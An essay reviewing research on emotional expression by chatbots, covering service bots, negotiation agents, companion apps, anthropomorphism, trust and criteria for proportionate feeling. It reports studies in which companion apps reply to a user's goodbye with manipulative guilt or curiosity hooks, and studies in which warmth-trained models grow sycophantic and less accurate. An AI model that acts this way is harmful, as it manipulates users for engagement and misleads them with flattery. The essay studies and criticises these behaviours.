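In the second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook and chatted with a cheerful or a neutral bot. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* reports that they also rated whether they approached the exchange as a social relationship or as a transaction. People who wanted a relationship tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who wanted a transaction rated the service worse when the bot was cheerful. Participants gave this rating of their approach after the chat, so enjoying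 the bot may have made them feel more sociable.

A third experiment, with 177 students, examined why cheerfulness helps bots so little. Good feeling spread from the bot to the customer, as it does from a human. But customers did not expect a machine to express emotion, and the violated expectation lowered their ratings. In an interview for Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, Elizabeth Han says the two effects "cancel each other out".

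If surprise causes the penalty, it should shrink as people get used to expressive chatbots. Han and colleagues ran their experiments in 2019 and 2020, when few customers had used a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation, so their result may already be out of date. But if people object because the bot can't really be delighted, familiarity won't reduce the penalty. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because the belief that machines have no feelings could lead people either to be surprised by the bot's delight or to object to it as false.

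### Joy, regret and anger when money is at stake

The other side's emotions in a negotiation may reveal what it will do, whereas an agent's mood in a customer service chat makes little difference to what the customer gets. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013), in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, tested whether people respond differently to the same emotional face when they think a human controls it. A computer program made all the decisions and chose the facial expressions, but the researchers told some participants they were dealing with another person.

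The first experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 6 points, and mutual defection earned each 3. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and the cooperator earned 0. Points improved the players' chances of winning $100.

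In every condition, the partner defected first and then copied the participant's previous move; only its facial expressions varied. One version smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant. The other smiled after exploiting the participant and showed regret after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance to cheat.

In the second experiment, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who made a fixed series of offers and looked either angry or neutral after the participants' offers. The researchers measured how far each seller's demands fell over six rounds, starting from the best possible deal of 760 points.

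| Result | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the cooperative face | 73% | 64% |
| Cooperation with the competitive face | 55% | 54% |
| Points conceded to the angry face | 287 | 167 |
| Points conceded to the neutral face | 102 | 157 |

De Melo and colleagues conclude that emotion affects people's decisions more when they believe it comes from a human. Their evidence is a significant effect under the human label and no significant effect under the computer label, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. For cooperation, the effect was 18 percentage points under the human label and 10 under the computer label. Based on the published statistics, the margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 23 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

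The evidence on anger is stronger. People conceded 185 more points to an angry counterpart than to a neutral one when it was labeled human, but only about 10 more when it was labeled a computer, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test statistics imply that only 12 people faced the angry "human" after exclusions. People also conceded less to a neutral human than to a neutral computer, which accounts for part of the difference. *Humans versus Computers* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2015), the journal version of this work, reports an effect of anger of d = 1.16 for a supposed human and d = 0.07 for a computer.

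People do sometimes respond to a computer's anger, though. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011), 150 people negotiated with what they knew was a computer. It expressed anger through a face or through text such as "I am starting to get really angry". People conceded more to an angry computer than to a happy one, and text worked about as well as faces, as van Kleef's theory predicts. But neither the angry nor the happy computer drew significantly different concessions from one that showed no emotion. As with approval and condemnation from chatbots, the effect looks larger when two opposites are compared with each other than when either is compared with a neutral version.

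Showing anger in a negotiation may help a computer less than it helps a human because people infer different things from it. An angry human may walk out even when staying would be profitable. A seller who assumes that a program follows fixed instructions has less reason to fear this, and can ignore its facial expression and respond to its offers instead.

A partner's expressions of joy and regret help a player guess whether the partner will cooperate again, and people seem able to use these cues even when the partner is a machine. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) studied players in Japan and the United States. Players usually cooperated less with machines than with humans. This gap disappeared when the machine showed cooperative emotions, even if its face suggested another culture, but remained when a machine from another culture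 showed competitive emotions.

Other results are less consistent with this. In the 2013 experiment, people cooperated at almost the same rate under the two labels when the face was competitive (55% and 54%), and any gap appeared with the cooperative face. *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that people cooperated just as little with humans as with computers when the emotion signalled an intention to compete. So friendly expressions from a machine do encourage cooperation, but it is unclear whether they lead people to cooperate with it as much as with a human.

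Expressions also need to match behaviour to influence people. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020) paired emotional faces with different strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The expressions affected how much people cooperated when their partner played generously, but not when it played an extortionate strategy, designed to take more than its share. The paper suggests that players did not believe the extortionist's expressions were genuine. Players may also have learned all they needed from the partner's moves.

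Fair behaviour alone may be enough to win cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) uses the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Agents based on language models overcame this penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

### Sympathy from a health chatbot

A bot that says it is sorry draws attention to the user's trouble rather than to itself, unlike one that says it is delighted. Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar studied this sympathetic kind of response in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018). Their chatbot gave medical information about a sensitive personal problem, either plainly or with an expression of sympathy, a claim to understand the user's feelings, or a claim to share them.

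In one experiment, 158 people read a conversation between a chatbot and a user. In another, 88 people talked to the chatbot themselves. People preferred advice that came with sympathy, or with a claim to share the user's feelings, over advice without emotion. The preference was particularly strong among those who were initially sceptical that machines could have social abilities.

This is the opposite of what Han and colleagues' explanation predicts, since sceptics should find an emotional machine the most surprising and rate it lowest. A pleasant surprise may raise ratings and an unwelcome one may lower them. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may be relieved that a chatbot is kind, while someone with a missing parcel mainly wants it found. Some of Han and colleagues' customers wanted a relationship like the one in the health setting, and they liked the cheerful bot.

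Liu and Sundar compared a sympathetic chatbot with an unemotional one, not with a human, so their results are compatible with the finding that sympathetic replies seem less empathic when labeled as coming from an AI. People can prefer a sympathetic chatbot to an unemotional one and still value the same sympathy more from a person.

### When emotion seems eerie

People may also find an emotional machine disturbing, even when they have nothing to gain or lose from it. The "uncanny valley" originally referred to the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler, tested whether a humanlike mind could produce the same unease.

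In virtual reality, 92 people watched the same emotional conversation between two characters. The researchers told some people that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether they described the conversation as scripted or spontaneous. People found the scene eeriest when they believed that a computer controlled the characters and the conversation was spontaneous.

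A scripted computer seemed less eerie than an unscripted one, which suggests that emotional words from a machine are not disturbing in themselves. When there is a script, the audience can credit the feelings to a human writer, as they would with an animated film. Without one, they have to consider that the machine may understand or feel something, or that it imitates feeling very well without having any.

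Users of today's chatbots are in much the same position as the people who believed the computer was improvising, because nobody writes the replies in advance. However, Stein and Ohler's participants watched two machines comfort each other. People who receive the comfort themselves may be less likely to find it eerie, just as people judge flattery more kindly when it is aimed at them.

### A chatbot that needs help

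A machine can also express distress, which usually makes people want to help. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label twenty pictures with a chatbot, after making clear that it was an AI. The chatbot got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong. It then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

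All the chatbots gave these excuses. Some stated them as facts, while others expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness, for example by calling the dust "so frustrating". The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was called "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", and whether it used emojis.

| Average response | Factual chatbot | Emotional chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, compassion and similar feelings (1–7) | 3.26 | 4.77 |
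| Trying to understand its situation (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to help it, such as by correcting a label (1–5) | 3.76 | 4.11 |

The effect was large on people's feelings (d of about 0.96) but much smaller on their willingness to help (about 0.34). Saying one would correct a label takes no effort, so the experiment doesn't show how much trouble people would go to.

Li and colleagues also scored how much comfort participants offered during the conversation, from 1 to 9, with scores from 1 to 3 for messages that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings. Converted back from the logarithms they report, typical scores were about 2.2 with the factual chatbot and 3.0 with the emotional one. Expressed distress therefore led people to offer more comfort, but most still offered little.

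The human name and the emojis also led participants to comfort the AI more, but neither significantly affected their willingness to help. Li and colleagues found evidence that empathy explained part of the effect of emotional expression. The same affective route operated here, even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. The study had no human condition, so it can't show whether participants would have helped a struggling human colleague more.

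### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies can profit when their chatbots express need. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users explicitly said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and more often in longer conversations.

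They then examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% averages the other five apps. The audit doesn't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training, for instance from fiction or users' responses.

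De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults each talked to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

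| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it "didn't even get an answer" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
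| "I exist solely for you" and "I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper reports that they increased engagement "by up to 14×", a ratio that is so high because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply led people to send between three and four more messages and stay less than a minute and a half longer.

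That reply held back a piece of information and expressed no feeling. Every participant whose continued conversation the researchers coded in this condition responded with curiosity. The plea of need kept people for the shortest time of the five. The ordinary farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies gave people something to answer, so a neutral question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat, might have kept some of them too. The experiment therefore shows that companion apps can delay people's departure, but not that emotion causes the delay.

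The researchers measured four feelings that might explain the effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short bursts of protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, although the plea seems designed to cause guilt. Fifteen minutes may be too short for people to form a relationship close enough to feel guilty.

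Politeness also kept some people writing. Among those who kept writing after the chatbot said it needed them, 54% answered politely and 21% objected. One person who was leaving told the chatbot to take care of itself, and another wrote "you're going to stop existing lol". Across all five manipulative replies, three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. This makes sense if the promise works through curiosity, but it is weak evidence about appeals to a bond. None of these experiments included people who had talked to the same companion for a year, and they may feel guilty about leaving it.

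### Which feelings people accept from a machine

No experiment has compared all these emotions, and most experiments had no human comparison. Any ranking of them therefore depends on studies that used different tasks and generations of technology.

Only some of the findings fit the simple hypothesis that people accept a machine's concern for them but reject its claims about its own inner life. It fits the findings that people welcomed sympathy from a health chatbot, responded coolly to a service bot that expressed delight, and found a computer that improvised emotion eerie. But it can't explain why people also welcomed the health chatbot's claim to share a user's feelings, why they felt for a chatbot that complained about dust, or why a computer's expressions of joy and regret encouraged cooperation.

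People's responses seem to depend more on what the emotion would require of them, given the machine's role. Sympathy from an adviser requires nothing. A game partner's regret reassures the other player, who responds to it if the partner's moves are consistent with it. A colleague's frustration after a mistake explains the mistake and calls for only a little patience. By contrast, people largely ignored an angry negotiator that demanded money when they knew it was a computer, and many resented a clinging companion that demanded their time.

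Cheerfulness is an exception, because a delighted service bot asks for nothing either, yet customers differed in how they responded to it. This suggests that people also object to emotion that doesn't help with what they came for. How strong the emotion should be is a separate question, since even welcome sympathy can be overdone.

People's behaviour is a poor measure of which emotions they accept from a machine. Someone who writes three more messages to a companion app may be charmed, curious, polite or angry, and the usage figures look the same in each case. The promise of one more thing kept people longest without making them any more inclined to quit the app, so a company that watched only usage and cancellations would have no reason to drop the tactic. Yet participants rated the promise as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye.

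## Human-likeness, attributed minds and trust

A chatbot that expresses feelings seems more like a person, and many researchers have reported that people trust human-like systems more. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites earlier work on conversational agents, avatars and robots in which anthropomorphism and trust rose together. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had features that don't affect how well it drives, such as a name, a gender and a voice.

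But "trust" can refer to several different responses, and newer experiments have found that human-likeness can increase one while reducing another or leaving it unchanged.

### Four responses that people call trust

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of positive expectations about its conduct. These expectations can concern competence, such as that a chatbot will get the dose of a medicine right, or intent, such as that it won't use a confession to sell something.

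Liking differs from both, and so does following advice, which is a behaviour rather than a belief. A patient may like her doctor and be sure he means well but still get a second opinion, and a driver may dislike a navigation system's voice but follow every direction it gives.

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues note in *Talking body* that researchers often measure trust in artificial agents with concepts from research on trust between people, such as competence and benevolence. Benevolence ratings are hard to interpret when the agent may have no intentions. A high rating could reflect the chatbot's manner or the user's opinion of the company that runs it.

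### What makes text seem human

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human. It draws on 395 replies, mostly from chatbots, that someone had described as human-like or harmful. Expressions of vulnerability suggest that the system can be emotionally hurt, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me. Please don't judge me." Expressions of identity and self-comparison suggest what kind of thing the system is, as when Google's LaMDA wrote "I think I am human at my core." Meta AI mentioned an air conditioner "that I never ended up using", which implies that it has a home and a past.

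After an everyday conversation with an AI, people explain how human it seemed by mentioning the conversation itself far more often than consciousness or morality. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

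The two studies are compatible. DeVrio and colleagues examined single replies, so they couldn't assess flow or speed. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told their chatbot not to claim human characteristics, so it made no startling claims about itself.

People's answers vary when researchers ask directly whether a chatbot is conscious. In the same study, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious on a 5-point scale. When Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, 43% gave the lowest possible score and the median was 6 out of 100. The two studies used different samples and questions. "Conscious" can also mean simply alert or responsive, so people who call a chatbot conscious don't necessarily believe it feels anything.

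### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested which qualities make people trust a chatbot and which make it seem human. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) for 58 participants, and its cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57.

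Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, which made nine combinations in each group. Participants had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it on 7-point scales. The table shows how much average ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Competence | no significant effect | 2.31 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
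| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect | 0.27 |

Warmth and cognitive empathy improved every rating, including frustration and similarity to the user, which the table leaves out. Competence improved every rating except human-likeness. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human and closer to the user, but no more trustworthy. So perceived human-likeness and trust can increase independently.

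Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, even though the researchers' instructions changed perceived competence and perceived warmth by similar amounts (2.97 and 2.83 points).

Trust rose by 0.54 points from minimal to medium warmth, but maximal warmth added almost nothing more. In Yu and Rau's study of validation, by contrast, trust fell at the highest levels.

The results for empathy are harder to interpret. Instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points but raised perceived competence by 0.80. Much of the effect on trust may therefore come from the chatbot seeming more competent. Instructions to show affective empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by 0.46, more than the cognitive empathy instructions did.

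Users may not separate cognitive from affective empathy as psychologists do. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 users in seven countries about emotional support from language models. Ratings of cognitive empathy, affective empathy and anthropomorphism were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one factor, "humanlikeness". People who rated a system higher on this factor also trusted it more. This agrees with the common claim that human-likeness increases trust, but a survey can't rule out that people who already trusted a system came to see it as more human.

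In the warmth and competence group, Kadambi and colleagues also found that the chatbot seemed more human when it discussed relationships or lifestyle than when it discussed biology or history (4.09 against 3.32). Trust did not differ significantly between these subjects.

All of these trust ratings are self-reports, but a study of teamwork also found that ability mattered more than human-likeness. *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023) gave twenty teams a voice-only AI teammate for a problem-solving task and varied how helpful it was and how human it sounded. Its helpfulness affected both trust and the team's performance. How human it sounded had no significant effect on trust, though with only twenty teams the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

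### Liked more and followed less

Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, found that people can like a human-like voice agent more than a robotic one but follow it less. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025) summarises her four experiments with the two kinds of agent.

In the first experiment, people answered trivia questions, learned the agent's answer and could then change their own. Those who thought the agent more human-like found it more likeable but changed their answers less. This is only a correlation, but the second experiment directly compared a human-like agent with a robotic one, using moral questions such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People preferred the human-like agent but conformed more to the robotic one, whether or not the agent behaved morally.

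In the third experiment, people playing the prisoner's dilemma became less cooperative with the human-like agent over time and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. Their cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. People also retaliate against other people, so their response to the human-like agent seems to have been more social but less friendly. The experienced computer users in Johnson and Gardner's study similarly turned against a computer on their team.

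The fourth experiment simulated a self-driving car. People again preferred the human-like agent, but whether they complied depended on the agent, its driving style and the situation. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* concludes that a robotic agent is better when safety depends on compliance. The driving experiment came closest to such a situation but found no consistent advantage for the robotic agent. Neither of the university's accounts gives sample sizes or effect sizes, so the gap between preferring an agent and complying with it could be large or small.

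Scott-Sharoni's explanation involves automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. A robotic voice may remind people they are dealing with a machine and so make its answer seem more reliable.

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants thought a machine was more confident than a person, even though both were equally accurate and equally fast. The paper reports seven experiments with between 52 and 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched the person and the machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The difference in perceived confidence was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions, and it depended on what participants already believed about each agent's ability.

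These experiments compared a machine with a human, so they don't show that sounding human makes a machine less credible. The machine seemed more confident than the person whether the researchers called it a robot or a computer algorithm. Contrary to Scott-Sharoni's result, a recorded human voice made some players in Lee's 2010 trivia experiment follow the computer's suggestions more often than synthetic speech did. Synthetic speech may have sounded worse in 2010, which could have made the computer seem less capable.

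### Crediting a chatbot with feelings

If people resist advice from a human-like agent, they may also resist advice from one they believe has feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested this with the same 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT's consciousness. Each person answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

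Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. The average was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience, so participants generally thought it could reason to some extent but felt very little. Gray, Gray and Wegner found the same division between agency and experience.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. After accounting for perceived intelligence, people switched slightly less often if they credited it with a greater capacity for experience.

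Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take it (−0.10). The data were about 50 times as probable if consciousness ratings had no link to taking advice as if they had a positive one.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. That would explain the result for experience, but not why people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted it more. Some people may give high ratings to everything, which could partly explain why ratings of consciousness and trust are correlated, but would not produce a correlation between a rating and a behaviour.

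ChatGPT's advice in this study was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own. Switching to its answers did not significantly improve their scores, so ignoring the advice did not leave them worse informed. The study didn't vary what people believed about ChatGPT, so it can't show that believing it has feelings makes them ignore its advice. The pattern could reverse for advice about a divorce, where understanding feelings matters more than knowing facts such as the population of Colombia.

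### The same design in six countries

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot more human-like and then measured trust with real stakes. They randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions. One had human-like design features, including a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies that varied in speed. Another was more sociable: it showed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The third had both sets of features, and the fourth had neither.

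The two sets together raised human-likeness ratings by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale, about twice as much as either did alone. They did not significantly change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed.

Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot. In the usual version of this game, a player gives points to a partner, the points multiply, and the partner decides how many to return. Participants could give up to 100 points and gave almost exactly the same number to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002). The data ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is good evidence that the design had little or no effect on this behaviour. The game mainly measures trust in a partner's fairness, so the design might still have changed how much people relied on the chatbot for facts.

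People sent more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot (d = 0.25), though it also wrote more, which may have encouraged them. In the first experiment, 76% of people said they would prefer a more human-like AI than the one they had just used. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make chatbots human-like, even if this doesn't increase trust.

The paper emphasises differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like chatbots and were keener to use AI again. Japanese participants reported less trust and were less keen to use AI again when the chatbot had only the human-like design features. But each version had only about 100 users per country. The analysis also covers six outcomes in six countries for three versions, which makes 108 comparisons. About five would be statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

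It is also unclear whether human-likeness caused the Japanese response. The abstract states that the changes increased anthropomorphism in all the countries, but the effect of the most human-like version was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Japanese participants may have disliked the emojis and slang without finding the chatbot any more human.

### Whether warmth is a sign of accuracy

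Participants in a study by Kadambi and colleagues trusted a warmer chatbot somewhat more. That extra trust may be misplaced, because making a model warmer can make it less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

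The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

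| Message to the model | Extra errors from warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Question with the user's incorrect belief | 11 |

The warm models' reliability therefore fell furthest below that of the originals when users were sad or mistaken. Sad users may be especially likely to want a warm chatbot, and users most need a chatbot to disagree with them when they are mistaken.

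Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

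These results show that a friendlier manner is not evidence of accuracy. They don't show that the warmest chatbot on the market is the least accurate, because they compare versions of the same model, whereas competing products also differ in size and training. They also don't show that Kadambi and colleagues' participants were wrong to trust the warmer chatbot. Its warmth came from written instructions, and when Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions instead of training, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

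A friendly tone may not be the cause of the errors either. The warm training replies also contained more validating language, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also come to validate false beliefs. Tone and validation can affect users differently too, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone alone had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. If warm models still made more errors after such training, that would be better evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy.

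## Criteria for proportionate emotional expression

A chatbot can be warm and accurate and still express too much or too little feeling. "What wonderful news!" suits a message about a long-awaited pregnancy, but not one about a renamed file. Emotional expression is proportionate when its strength matches the importance of the event and the speaker's role. This definition does not specify how to judge an event's importance. Philosophers mostly ask what the event merits, while psychologists measure what observers expect, and the two can differ.

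### What an event merits

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object merits it, as a danger merits fear. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, adds a proportionality condition: the stronger the emotion, the more its object must merit it. An emotion can therefore be the wrong kind, like fear of a harmless moth, or it can be too strong or too weak. Someone who feels slightly ashamed of a very shameful act underreacts, and someone who intensely admires a slightly admirable person overreacts. Mason allows that a range of strengths may be proportional to the same event, so there need not be one right amount of joy at a promotion.

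The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that people often confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good to feel. One version of this mistake, which they called the moralistic fallacy, is to infer that an emotion isn't fitting because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if nobody ought to laugh. A recently widowed parent may have to hold back grief for the children's sake, but the death is no less sad. An emotion also isn't fitting just because it is useful. In an example Mason gives, a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire something that is not admirable. Admiring it would be prudent, but that wouldn't make it admirable.

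The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that expresses delight at a dull poem. The delight is out of proportion to the poem's quality, even if it is kind and encourages the poet to keep writing.

In *The good fit*, Yao (2023) accepts these examples but objects to separating fit from morality altogether. On the Aristotelian view she defends, people feel accurately only if they care about the right things, so calling a feeling fitting also praises it morally. D'Arms and Jacobson had already offered a counterexample to this kind of view, in which a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost may do best to feel no fear, although the battle really is fearsome. This dispute matters less for judging a chatbot than it might seem, because Yao agrees that the good or harm a feeling does can't by itself make it accurate or inaccurate.

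The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* distinguishes fitting emotions from warranted ones, a distinction that matters more for chatbots because they usually know only what the user has told them. Fear of something harmless is unfitting, but it is warranted if the person has good evidence of danger. Similarly, if a user describes a colleague's cruel email but leaves out the insult that provoked it, a chatbot's indignation would be warranted by the story but might not fit what happened. It is unreasonable to blame the chatbot for missing a fact it never had, but a chatbot that has received one-sided accounts of thousands of quarrels has good reason to express less indignation.

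It is also unclear what the "strength" of an emotion includes. The simplest answer is how serious the emotion represents its object to be. Mason rejects this answer, arguing that a fitting emotion needs both an accurate picture of its object and a motivation that the reasons support. In Mason's example, Beatrice recognises that she has done something gravely wrong but feels little urge to make amends. Her guilt represents the offence accurately but still seems too weak.

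If Mason is right, the emotional words in a reply are only part of what needs to be proportionate. A chatbot that writes "I'm devastated to hear about the fire" and then offers ten decorating tips treats the loss as minor despite describing it as serious. A reply with no emotional words that asked whether everyone was safe and where the user would sleep that night might be more proportionate.

### What observers expect

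Perceived appropriateness is how well an emotion meets an observer's expectations for the situation. In one experiment, 169 people watched an actor respond to a provocation of low, medium or high severity with either anger or a neutral expression. Their judgements of appropriateness depended on whether the actor showed the right type of emotion, whether an expected emotion was missing, and whether the intensity and timing were right. Showing no emotion can therefore be inappropriate too. If a user writes that her father died this morning and a chatbot replies with only a checklist of funeral paperwork, most people would notice the missing sympathy first.

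An emotion can match what observers expect without fitting the event. D'Arms made this point in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, using the example of a teenager who has concluded that there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels ashamed because his family and society condemn it. He believes his shame is unfitting, and a survey of his neighbours could not prove him wrong because it would only show what they feel. Similarly, even if 90% of users approve of a chatbot's excitement about their business plans, the plans may be too poor to merit it.

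Expectations also depend on the speaker's job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rules" for social norms about what people should feel in a given situation. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), she described how airlines expected flight attendants to be warm towards passengers, while debt collectors had to suppress sympathy for debtors. Display rules are related norms about which emotions people should show, whatever they feel. They apply easily to a chatbot, but feeling rules may not, because it is unclear whether a chatbot has any feelings to manage.

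Intense emotional displays are risky in service work, even when the emotion is of the right kind. Cheshin, Amit and van Kleef found that customers trusted service workers who displayed intense emotion less than those who displayed mild emotion, because the intense displays seemed less appropriate and less authentic. Yu and Rau similarly found that trust fell when an AI's validation became extravagant. This effect may be another reason why cheerfulness helps service bots so little.

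A general-purpose chatbot has a harder job than a flight attendant because its role can change from one message to the next. A user may ask about a tax form and then mention that the form is for a dead husband's estate. No physical cue, such as a uniform or counter, marks the change, so the chatbot has to infer from the message that its role is no longer only to give tax advice.

### Which criteria carry over to a machine

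The criteria from philosophy and psychology, together with two that matter particularly for machines, give the following questions to ask about a reply.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Does the event merit this emotion? | Congratulating a user on an inheritance and ignoring the death |
| Strength | Does it merit this much? | "Incredible!!!" in response to a renamed file |
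| Object | Is the emotion about the right thing? | An apology about the chatbot's embarrassment when the user has lost a day's work |
| Duration | Does it last as long as it should? | Joking with a user who reported a death two messages earlier |
| Role | Does it suit this speaker? | A bank's chatbot telling a customer it has missed her |
| Truthfulness | Does the speaker have the state it claims? | "I cried when I read this" |
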